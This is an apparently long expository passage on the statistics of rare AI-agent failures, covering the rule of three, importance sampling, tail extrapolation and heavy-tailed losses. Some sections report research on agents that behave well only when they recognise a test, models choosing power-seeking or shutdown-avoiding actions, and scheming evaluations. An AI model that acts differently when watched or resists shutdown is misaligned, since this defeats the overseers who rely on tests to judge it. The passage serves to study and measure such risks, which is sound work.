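The model also assumes that the operator never withdraws profit. B has a 25% chance of surviving forever only because its balance can grow large enough to absorb $100,000 losses. If the operator withdraws everything above $50,000, any incident causes ruin. The chance of ruin within 10,000 episodes then rises from 42% to 63%, and eventual ruin becomes certain.

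### Why the horizon matters

No reserve can grow large enough to absorb an unrecoverable event. If every episode carries the same nonzero chance of such an event, however small, ruin is eventually certain.

This makes the probability of ultimate ruin useless for comparing such agents. One agent might have a one-in-a-million chance of an unrecoverable event per episode, and another a one-in-a-billion chance. Both are certain to be ruined eventually, but over a million episodes their chances of ruin are 63% and 0.1%. A ruin probability is therefore useful for comparison only if it is given for a stated horizon.

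An argument that unrecoverable harm is inevitable likewise depends on the hazard staying constant, or at least not falling too quickly. Suppose the hazard is 1% this year. If it stays there, the chance of the harm occurring within a century is 63%. If it halves every year, the yearly hazards add up to 2%, and the chance that the harm ever occurs is just under 2%. In general, the chance that the harm never occurs is above zero only if the yearly hazards have a finite sum and none of them is 100%.

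Even an event that is certain to happen eventually can be unlikely for a long time. If the hazard is 1% divided by the number of the year (0.5% in year two, 0.1% in year ten), the sum is infinite and the event is certain to happen eventually, but the chance that it happens in the first century is only about 5%. Anyone who assumes a constant or falling hazard therefore needs evidence of whether safety is improving and, if it is, how quickly the hazard falls.

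### When the firm's losses stop

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose only what they have invested. If agent B loses customers $100,000 and its operator has $50,000, the operator pays $50,000 and goes bankrupt, and the customers bear the remaining $50,000.

Ruin probability does not measure how much of a loss the operator leaves unpaid. Over the first 4,166 episodes, B's chance of ruining its operator is 34% whether its loss is $100,000 or $10 million. If ruin occurs in that period, the average unpaid loss is about $27,000 with the smaller loss and $9.9 million with the larger. A regulator should therefore ask for the expected unpaid loss as well.

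Limited liability can also change which agent the operator prefers. Suppose again that the owners withdraw all profit above a $50,000 reserve. The operator can then lose at most about $50,000 in an incident, so B's expected cost to the operator is $5 per episode instead of $10. B's average profit per episode while the firm is in business rises from $2 to $7, and A's stays at $2. B looks better to an owner who doesn't much mind bankruptcy, although the total harm is the same and customers bear half of the harm from B.

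Insurance could correct some of this. A post from LawAI, a research institute, argues that insurance can make the insured more careful when they had too little incentive to be. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street gets most of the benefit. An insurer that would have to pay B's full $100,000 has a similar reason to demand better safeguards.

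That requires insurers to offer cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Semafor described AI companies' risks as larger than traditional insurers can cover.

Insurers can also run out of money. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates a market in which an insurer's capital limits what it can pay, and the insured firm bears any shortfall. Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 filing to go public that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could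 be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the company has promised some uncapped indemnities, and that its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in such a filing, so the warning is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It does mean investors cannot assume insurance would cover one. Once a loss exceeds what the operator, the developer and their insurers can pay, the victims bear the rest unless a government pays.

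## Rare failures and what a clean test record proves

Tail statistics are calculated from observed losses, and a test of an agent that rarely fails often produces none. Agent B, which loses $100,000 in 0.01% of episodes, has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without an incident. Its measured incident rate, CVaR and maximum drawdown would then all be zero. Agent A would have about 20 incidents in a test of the same length and look far worse.

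### The rule of three

A clean record limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If each episode fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983. The bound has 95% confidence because an agent with a failure rate above 3/n would produce a clean record at most 5% of the time. Other confidence levels use a different number in place of 0.05. In *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies in simulation, about 45 clean episodes rule out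 a failure rate above 5% with 90% confidence.

After 1,000 clean episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If a failure costs $100,000, the record is still consistent with an expected loss of $300 per episode, 30 times agent B's true figure, and a 99% CVaR of $30,000.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected loss still possible, at $100,000 per failure | Chance that agent B produces this record |
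|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $3,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $300 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | $30 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $10 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | $3 | 0.005% |

Ruling out a failure rate above 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 clean episodes. A test that tolerates no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent ten times safer than B, with a failure rate of 0.001%, would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 episodes. If the developer decides in advance to allow one failure, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, so the test needs about 47,000 episodes. The safer agent then passes 92% of the time.

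The bound also depends on how many tests the developer ran. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of an agent for 1,000 episodes each and releases one that had no failures. If every version has a failure rate of 0.3%, each has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, but the chance that at least one does is 40%. Readers therefore need to know about the other nine versions to interpret the released version's record.

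### Zeros in published results

Developers often report a failure rate of zero without giving an upper bound. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a rate of 0.0% of samples in one test, and a study of scheming in which a version of o4-mini never misgraded its work in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate in the second case could still be as high as 0.11%.

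A count of zero failures is even less useful for comparing two models. In one of their examples, a model has to write code that compares two secret values without leaking information through the time it takes. Two thousand runs of the original model usually produce no insecure code, and neither do 2,000 runs of a version trained to be more secure. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that the training had made the failure rarer.

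Kaur gives a formula for such comparisons. Suppose a developer claims that an update has halved agent B's failure rate to 0.005%. After 1,000 clean episodes, the record is only 1.05 times as likely under the new rate as under the old one. The ratio reaches ten after about 46,000 clean episodes, but even if the claim is true, the agent has only a 10% chance of completing that many without a failure.

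Small tests work well for common failures. A clean run on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, bounds the rate of harmful answers at 0.57%, and 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a rate above 1%. Kaur also calculates that, for choosing between rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on AdvBench carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers in 520.

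### What counts as an independent episode

The n in the rule of three is the number of independent episodes, which can be much smaller than the number the developer ran. If a test consists of 100 tasks with ten repeats each, and the agent either always fails a given task or never does, the repeats add no information. The bound is 3%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent episodes would give. Copies of an agent that share a fault cause a similar problem when they all run under the same conditions.

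Testing the steps of a task separately requires even more assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. The testers divide the task into milestones, start the agent just before each one and see whether it gets past. In these tests, a clean record means that the agent never succeeds.

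In one example, an agent fails all ten tries at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, that record is still consistent with a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone. The agent's chance of completing the whole task then depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 tries. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance stays below 1% for only ten tries. The same test record can therefore be much less reassuring when files or notes survive a failed attempt.

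Both results assume that the agent never has a better chance in deployment than it had from the states that the testers prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check this. It is also not enough for the assumption to hold on average. Suppose that in 1% of deployments the agent finds a trick that gets it past every milestone, and otherwise it always fails. Each milestone then has a 1% success rate. If successes were independent, the agent would get past two milestones once in 10,000 deployments, but it actually does so in 1% of them.

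### The limit for safety-critical software

Engineers reached the same limit decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

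Reliability growth models predict a program's future failure rate from how quickly it improves as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.08% over six versions of a program. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy does not remove the limit on what testing can prove. If an agent and a separate monitor each fail once in 10,000 episodes, and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish this independence at very low failure rates. Confirming that joint failure rate directly would take about 300 million episodes in which the two never fail together.

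*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Littlewood and Strigini took a similar view of ultra-high reliability in the same year. It adds that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim on scientific grounds are relatively modest.

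Developers can often test agents faster than flight software. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second for hours, and testers can do little to speed it up. Agents often do short tasks, and a developer can run thousands of episodes in parallel. If an episode costs $2 in model fees, 30,000 episodes cost $60,000, which is less than one of agent B's losses. Testing for a failure rate of one in a billion this way would cost $6 billion, and a system with billions of uses a day would still fail daily at that rate.

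### What prior knowledge adds

The rule of three ignores everything except the test record. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible failure rate before the test, and uses the record to update it. The answer can be far more reassuring than the rule of three, but it depends heavily on the prior. The table gives the expected loss after 1,000 clean episodes if a failure costs $100,000:

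| Belief before the test | Expected loss per episode after the test |
|---|---|
| All failure rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely | $100 |
| Jeffreys prior, a common alternative with more weight near 0% and 100% | $50 |
| As in the first row, plus 9,998 earlier clean episodes | $9 |
| 50% chance that the failure is impossible; otherwise as in the first row | $0.10 |

All four rows have the same test record, yet the results differ by a factor of 1,000. The first row uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the failure rate after n clean episodes as 1/(n + 2). This rule is cautious. After 1,000 clean episodes, it gives only a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean.

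A strong prior can be reasonable if good evidence supports it. An agent whose access token cannot delete anything is very unlikely to delete a database, and an engineer can check the token's permissions without running any episodes. A long record from an earlier version may also count as evidence if the new version is similar enough. But in the third row, 1,000 new clean episodes lower the expected loss only from $10 to $9, so nearly all the reassurance comes from the earlier evidence. A developer who reports a figure like that should also report the prior and explain why a sceptic should accept it.

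### Importance sampling

Another way to measure a rare failure is to sample from a different model that fails more often, then correct for the difference. This is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability that the model under test gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the second model, called the proposal, gives the same answer. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. After drawing k answers from the proposal, the estimate of the failure rate is

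(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the k answers.

Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the proposal once in ten, and every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal. Of 500 answers from the proposal, about 50 will be harmful. Each has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 0.01%, which is the original model's true rate. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

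The estimate is unbiased (right on average) as long as the proposal can give every harmful answer that the original model can. Its precision depends on how much the weights vary. In this example they are all equal, and the typical error is about 13% of the true rate. Direct sampling would take over 550,000 answers to be as precise.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to five models with safety training. They first asked each model 313 harmful questions from a standard benchmark, 10,000 times each, and had another model judge the answers:

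| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one answer each | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For many questions, then, a model that gives one safe answer still has a small chance of giving a harmful one. The figures in the last column would keep rising with more tries. The probability of a harmful answer to each question on a single try is a better measure because it does not depend on the number of tries.

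Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to estimate these probabilities about as well. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. This reduction is large, though much smaller than in the example with equal weights.

Angell and colleagues could check only the less rare failures. When they compared the two methods on the harmful questions, they left out every question for which direct sampling had found no harmful answer, which was 82% of the questions for Olmo-3-7B. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean answers show only that the rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.03%. That is too few answers to confirm or refute an estimate such as the five in a trillion that the method gave for one question to Phi-4.

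The results also depend strongly on wording. Angell and colleagues had a model paraphrase each question 25 times without trying to make it more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one question to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore poorly predict what happens when thousands of users ask the same question in their own words.

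### Why long episodes are harder

A model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the weight p(x)/q(x) is the product of one factor per token. Small differences between the two models can therefore build up into enormous weights over a long episode, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains. If every factor is 1.01, the weight is about 1.1 after ten tokens and nearly 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. A few samples with such large weights can determine the whole estimate.

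The estimate can also be wrong when the proposal rarely samples one of the ways to fail. Suppose an agent can destroy data either with a delete command or by overwriting a file, and both are equally likely. If the proposal almost always uses the delete command, most estimates will be about half the true rate, and nothing in the samples will reveal the error. Very occasionally, the samples will include an overwritten file, and its huge weight will make the estimate far too high.

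Yang and colleagues trained proposals to limit these problems and tested them on more than 300 kinds of rare event, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In one set of tests, with events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. But the models were GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, both tiny by current standards, and the events were things like particular tokens appearing in a text. None of the tests involved an agent using tools over a long task.

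Weighted ensemble sampling draws answers from the original model, so it needs no proposal. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its answers, copy those that seem likely to end in harm, and drop some of the rest. They adjust each answer's weight so that the total stays the same. Suppose five of 100 unfinished answers look risky and each answer has a weight of 1%. The method might continue 50 copies of the risky ones, with a weight of 0.1% each, and 50 of the others, with 1.9% each. If two of the risky copies and none of the others end in harm, the estimated failure rate is 0.2%.

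Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased even if the guesses about which answers look risky are poor, though poor guesses make it less precise. The method is useful for severe failures because nobody has to create a more dangerous model to measure them. The published version needs access to the model's internal activity to pick out the risky answers, so an outside tester who can only send prompts could not use it.

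### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Importance sampling estimates the risk of a given prompt, but a deployed model will receive many prompts that nobody tested. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that, at the scale on which people use these models, events never seen in development are likely to become prominent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how risky the worst of those prompts will be. Their method has five steps:

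1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be informative even if every answer in the test was safe.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about one prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest score, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
4. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, and fit a straight line.
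5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random values. For a wide class of distributions, the far tail is close to a straight line on a plot like this.

Suppose the one-in-100 prompt has a probability of 10^−5 and the one-in-1,000 prompt has 10^−4. With this score, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a fifth. The exponent goes from 5 to 4, then to 3.2 and 2.56, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have a probability of about 10^−2.56, or 0.28%.

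Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across tests of different sizes, they report that 72% were that close and that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of over 3,000 on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

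Most of these forecasts are for the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This probability is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. The forecasts were still accurate in a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword.

For the test closest to agent behaviour, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). They asked the model to choose between two actions, one of which might gain it power or prevent its shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of the bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. A model's choice between two options may also differ from what it does in the middle of a task.

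Small risks can add up over many prompts even when no single prompt is dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they started from 1,000 prompts.

### Training for forecastable failures

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prefer extrapolation to importance sampling for severe failures, because causing many of them on purpose may be dangerous even in a test. But they found that extrapolated forecasts can be badly wrong. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

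They trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight out to the size of the deployment. If the tail bends upwards beyond the test data, the forecast will be too low. The second is that the test contains the kinds of prompt that turn out to be worst in deployment. If a dangerous kind is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and drawing it better won't help.

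In one experiment, a small model played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was an attack optimised against the model, and the rest were milder attempts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no optimised attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts will usually contain at least one. A risk forecast based on a test without these attacks would be too low, however carefully the tester made it.

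Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model during training to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split the prompts at random into a small test set and a large set that stood in for deployment. They made a forecast from the first, measured its error on the second, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. On passwords the model had not seen in training, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, which means the error itself fell by a factor of about eight. In a second setting, where a simple agent crosses a grid with occasional traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14 and the error by a factor of about four.

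The improvement in the password game was much larger than the improvement from ordinary safety training, which was less than sixfold. On the grid, however, simply training the agent to perform better reduced the squared error by a factor of 15, so the special training had no advantage until the researchers also corrected the forecasts. They had also designed both settings so that the original forecast would be too low. On the real toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of only 3.2.

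Training a model to be predictable can make it more dangerous, because it can match a forecast by failing more often. When Schwarzer and Niekum ran an early version without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method prevents this by ignoring any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk score. With that safeguard, training lowered both the forecast error and the highest leak probability.

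Because the score considers only the first token, a model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in the answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with 8,064 longer answers from each of several versions of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 answers, and the trained version in none. The method still requires a developer willing to retrain the model, so it does not help an outside evaluator who must judge the model as it is.

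### When deployment differs from the test

All these methods measure a particular agent under particular conditions, and attackers change those conditions on purpose. Suppose one wording in 100,000 makes an agent hand over customer data. A test of 1,000 random wordings has a 99% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers, and their forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same source.

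Testers can narrow this gap by using skilled attackers. Kaur gives the example of a hypothetical team that would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team tries once to break a model and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, which is much stronger evidence than a few hundred random prompts would provide. A real team would have to measure its own rates. A team that breaks nearly every model, safe or unsafe, provides almost no evidence when it fails.

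Changing an agent also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. A new model, a new tool or broader permissions can introduce failures that the previous version could not have had, so earlier results count only to the extent that the operator can argue the change does not matter. An operator who updates an agent every week and relies on testing alone would need 30,000 clean episodes a week to keep ruling out a 0.01% failure rate.

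A clean test record is harder to interpret when the agent can tell that it is being tested. Suppose an agent recognises 99% of test episodes and behaves perfectly in those. A clean record of 30,000 episodes then contains only about 300 that it treated as real use, and the bound on its failure rate in deployment is 1% instead of 0.01%. If it recognises every test, even a million clean episodes provide no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts one strategy for everything it takes to be a test, running more tests only measures that strategy more precisely.

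Finally, every method needs a definition of failure before it can count failures. AgentDojo scored one leak, a calendar invitation, as a failed attack, so a thousand leaks like it would still produce a record with no failures. Importance sampling has the same limitation because the tester has to specify the harmful event, and extrapolation needs a risk score that captures it.

The evidence for the newer methods also comes mostly from single answers. Angell and colleagues did not test models that reason before answering or conversations with more than one exchange. They suggest simulating the user in longer conversations, but the estimate would then depend on how realistic the simulated user was. An agent's episode can involve hundreds of actions, and databases, websites and people that respond to them. A simulation would have to reproduce all of these well enough for rare failures to occur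 at the right rate.

Observing an agent in real use requires no simulation, but its failures can cause real losses. An operator can limit these by initially capping what the agent may spend. With a cap of $1,000 per episode, the 0.3% bound from 1,000 clean test episodes limits the expected financial loss to $3 per episode instead of $300, provided the failure rate in real use is no higher than in the test. Even if every episode failed, each would lose at most $1,000. The cap has to be outside the agent's control and apply to the episode's total spending.

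## Heavy-tailed losses and the error of tail estimates

Agent B's losses are rare but all the same size, so a single one shows how bad a failure is. Real losses vary in size, and if they have a heavy tail, even hundreds of recorded losses can leave the mean and the CVaR largely unknown, because both depend on losses bigger than any in the record.

### The tail index

In a power-law tail, the chance of a loss above x falls like x to the power −a, where a is the tail index. The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, which starts at a smallest loss m:

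P(X > x) = (m/x)^a, for x ≥ m.

A loss ten times as large is 1,000 times as rare if the tail index is 3, but only ten times as rare if the index is 1.

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, show that for a Pareto loss X with index a, the average of X^n is finite only if a is greater than n. The variance is therefore finite only if a is above 2, and the mean only if a is above 1. When a is 1 or less, the average loss never settles as more losses are added, and tends to keep rising. Such distributions are easy to produce. For example, if U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then 1/U has an index of 1 and an infinite mean.

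For a Pareto tail, CVaR is a fixed multiple of VaR:

CVaR = a/(a − 1) × VaR.

If losses have a Pareto tail, CVaR is a multiple of VaR that depends only on the tail index. The multiple is 1.5 when the index is 3, 3 when it is 1.5, and 11 when it is 1.1. When the index is 1 or below, CVaR has no finite value.

Suppose three versions of agent A all have a loss in 2% of episodes, and the loss averages $500 in each, but the losses follow Pareto distributions with different indices:

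| Tail index | Smallest loss | VaR at 99.99% | CVaR at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $333 | $1,900 | $2,900 |
| 1.5 | $167 | $5,700 | $17,100 |
| 1.1 | $45 | $5,600 | $61,800 |

The three agents have the same incident rate and the same expected loss. The last two also have almost the same VaR, but one has 3.6 times the CVaR of the other.

### Why averages settle slowly and usually come out low

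When the variance is finite, the typical error of a sample mean shrinks with the square root of the number of losses, so halving it takes four times the data. When the tail index a is between 1 and 2, the largest loss dominates the error. The largest of n losses is typically about n^(1/a) times the smallest, and its effect on the average is that amount divided by n, so the error shrinks like n^(1/a − 1). Halving it then takes 2^(a/(a − 1)) times the data, which is 8 times at an index of 1.5 and about 2,000 times at 1.1.

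The sample mean of heavy-tailed losses is also more often too low than too high. In *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, Cirillo and Taleb (2016) drew 1,000 values from a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.8, a minimum of 100 and a cut-off at 100 million. The sample mean was 3,516, about 60% of the true mean of 5,940. Values above 1 million account for 64% of the true mean but occur only once in about 1,600 draws. A sample of 1,000 has a 54% chance of containing none, and the means of samples without one average about 2,100. The sample mean is still right on average, because the few samples that contain an enormous value have means that are far too high. Over 1,000 samples of this size, the sample means averaged 5,882.

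CVaR has the same problem and is estimated from less data, since a 99% CVaR from 1,000 episodes averages only the ten worst. For the version of agent A with an index of 1.1, the worst 0.01% of episodes account for 66% of the 99% CVaR. A test of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of including none of them, in which case the estimate averages about a third of the true value. In the other 10% of tests, it averages about seven times the true value. At an index of 3, the worst 0.01% of episodes account for less than 5% of the 99% CVaR, so missing them has little effect on the estimate.

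VaR is easier to estimate than CVaR because it doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) notes that for heavy-tailed losses and high tail levels, the error in VaR is typically much smaller than the error in CVaR.

Assuming a Pareto tail allows some extrapolation, but not much. According to *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017), N observations are generally too few to estimate CVaR for a tail with probability much smaller than 1/N. That limit is optimistic, because it assumes the Pareto model is exactly right.

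### Guarantees that need a maximum loss

Some methods give a guaranteed upper bound on CVaR without assuming a shape for the tail, but they need a maximum possible loss b. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, derive one from the largest likely gap between the observed distribution and the true one. At 95% confidence, that gap is

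ε = √(ln 20/(2n)) for n episodes.

After 1,000 episodes, ε is 3.9%, which is wider than the 1% tail, so the upper bound on the 99% CVaR is b, whatever losses the test produced. The test results start to lower the bound only after about 15,000 episodes. At 60,000 episodes, the bound is half of b plus half of the measured 99.5% CVaR.

The bound is loose because it must hold for any distribution of losses below b. After 1,000 clean episodes, the rule of three gives a tighter bound on the 99% CVaR, 30% of b. Both bounds are proportional to b, however, so doubling the assumed maximum loss doubles even the bound from a clean test.

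Xu and colleagues also rely on a maximum loss, in a theorem about how many episodes an insurer needs before prices based on agents' logs beat a flat price per product. The number of episodes grows with the fourth power of the maximum loss, so doubling the maximum requires 16 times as many episodes if the logs are no more informative than before.

### Fitting a tail

A fitted tail extends the distribution beyond the largest observed loss. The analyst first chooses a threshold and discards every loss below it, because a power law rarely describes small losses. The excesses over the threshold then approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD), whatever the original distribution, as long as it is one of the common kinds and the threshold is high enough. If Y is the excess,

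P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ),

where s sets the scale and ξ, the shape, is 1/a for a heavy tail. The analyst finds the values of ξ and s that make the observed excesses most likely.

The Hill estimator is a simpler alternative. It takes the k largest losses, divides each by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of these ratios and inverts the result. Suppose the five largest losses are $16,000, $8,000, $4,000, $4,000 and $2,000. The ratios are 8, 4, 2, 2 and 1, the average logarithm is 0.97, and the estimated tail index is 1.03. If the largest loss had been $64,000, the estimate would be 0.80, and the fitted mean would be infinite instead of finite because the index is below 1.

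Five losses are far too few to estimate the tail. The standard error of the Hill estimate is about a/√k. With k = 50 tail losses and an estimate of 1.3, the 95% interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.66, so CVaR could be anywhere from 2.5 times VaR to infinite. With 500 tail losses, the interval narrows to between 1.19 and 1.41, which puts CVaR between 3.4 and 6.4 times VaR. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the largest 1% to 5% of the sample as the tail. At 5%, getting 500 tail losses requires 10,000 losses in total, or 500,000 episodes of agent A.

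Choosing the threshold is the main judgement. If it is too low, ordinary losses bias the fit, and if it is too high, too few losses remain to measure anything. Analysts usually plot the estimate for many thresholds and look for a range where it stays level. In such a plot for the costs of fighting wildfires in Alberta, Chen and Wang find a level range near the top 5% and read off an index of 0.85. A similar plot for AT&T's share price has no level range. Analysts also commonly plot the average excess over rising thresholds and look for a straight line, but this check fails when the mean is infinite, which is when they most need it.

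An analyst also has to decide which losses to pool. Hill estimates of the tail index can be inaccurate when losses depend on one another, as they would if one coordinated attack hit 700 agents. An update that changes an agent's permissions may also change the tail of its loss distribution, so pooling losses from before and after the update could produce an index that describes neither version.

A fit to bank losses shows how uncertain a tail estimate can remain. The fit, which Cirillo and Taleb cite, comes from a 2004 study in which Moscadelli analysed about 47,000 losses at 89 banks from failed processes, people and systems. In asset management, 107 of 1,109 losses were above the threshold, and the fitted shape parameter ξ was 0.85, which corresponds to a tail index of about 1.2. The 99% CVaR calculated from this fit is seven times the VaR. But the usual standard error, (1 + ξ)/√107, gives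 a 95% interval for ξ of about 0.5 to 1.2. CVaR would be a little over twice VaR at the lower end of that interval and infinite at the upper end.

### The dispute over infinite means

Moscadelli's data covers banks' operational losses. Regulators expected banks to hold capital against these losses, based in some cases on the banks' own models. Asset management had one of the lighter tails among the eight business lines, six of which had a fitted tail index below 1. Cirillo and Taleb count three lines as significantly below 1, while Chen and Wang count two. A model with an index below 1 has an infinite mean and therefore an infinite CVaR, which no amount of capital can cover.

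*Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examined what such models would mean for managing risk, including for diversification. (LDA is the loss distribution approach, which models frequency and severity separately.) When the mean is infinite, pooling losses can raise their combined VaR above the sum of their separate VaRs. Far into the tail, the combined VaR of n independent Pareto losses with tail index a is about n^(1/a) times the VaR of one. For ten losses, that is about 3.2 times at an index of 2 but 27 times at 0.7. Pooling ten losses with an index of 0.7 therefore takes nearly three times as much capital as covering each one separately. One business line with an infinite mean also gives the whole bank an infinite mean, because the heaviest tail dominates the total.

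A bank cannot lose more than it has, so its mean loss must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb argue that the mean only appears infinite because the maximum loss is too remote to have a visible effect on the data. They choose a maximum H, such as the bank's total value, and convert the losses to a scale on which H lies at infinity. They fit the tail on that scale in the usual way, then convert the result back. Well below H the two scales are almost identical, so the fit hardly changes, but the mean and CVaR become finite.

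The assumed maximum loss strongly affects the CVaR estimate. For corporate finance, Cirillo and Taleb get a 99% CVaR of about 20 times VaR if the bank can lose at most 100 billion. Halving that maximum lowers CVaR by 13% and leaves VaR almost unchanged. They consider this tolerable and say their conclusions hold as long as the maximum has the right order of magnitude.

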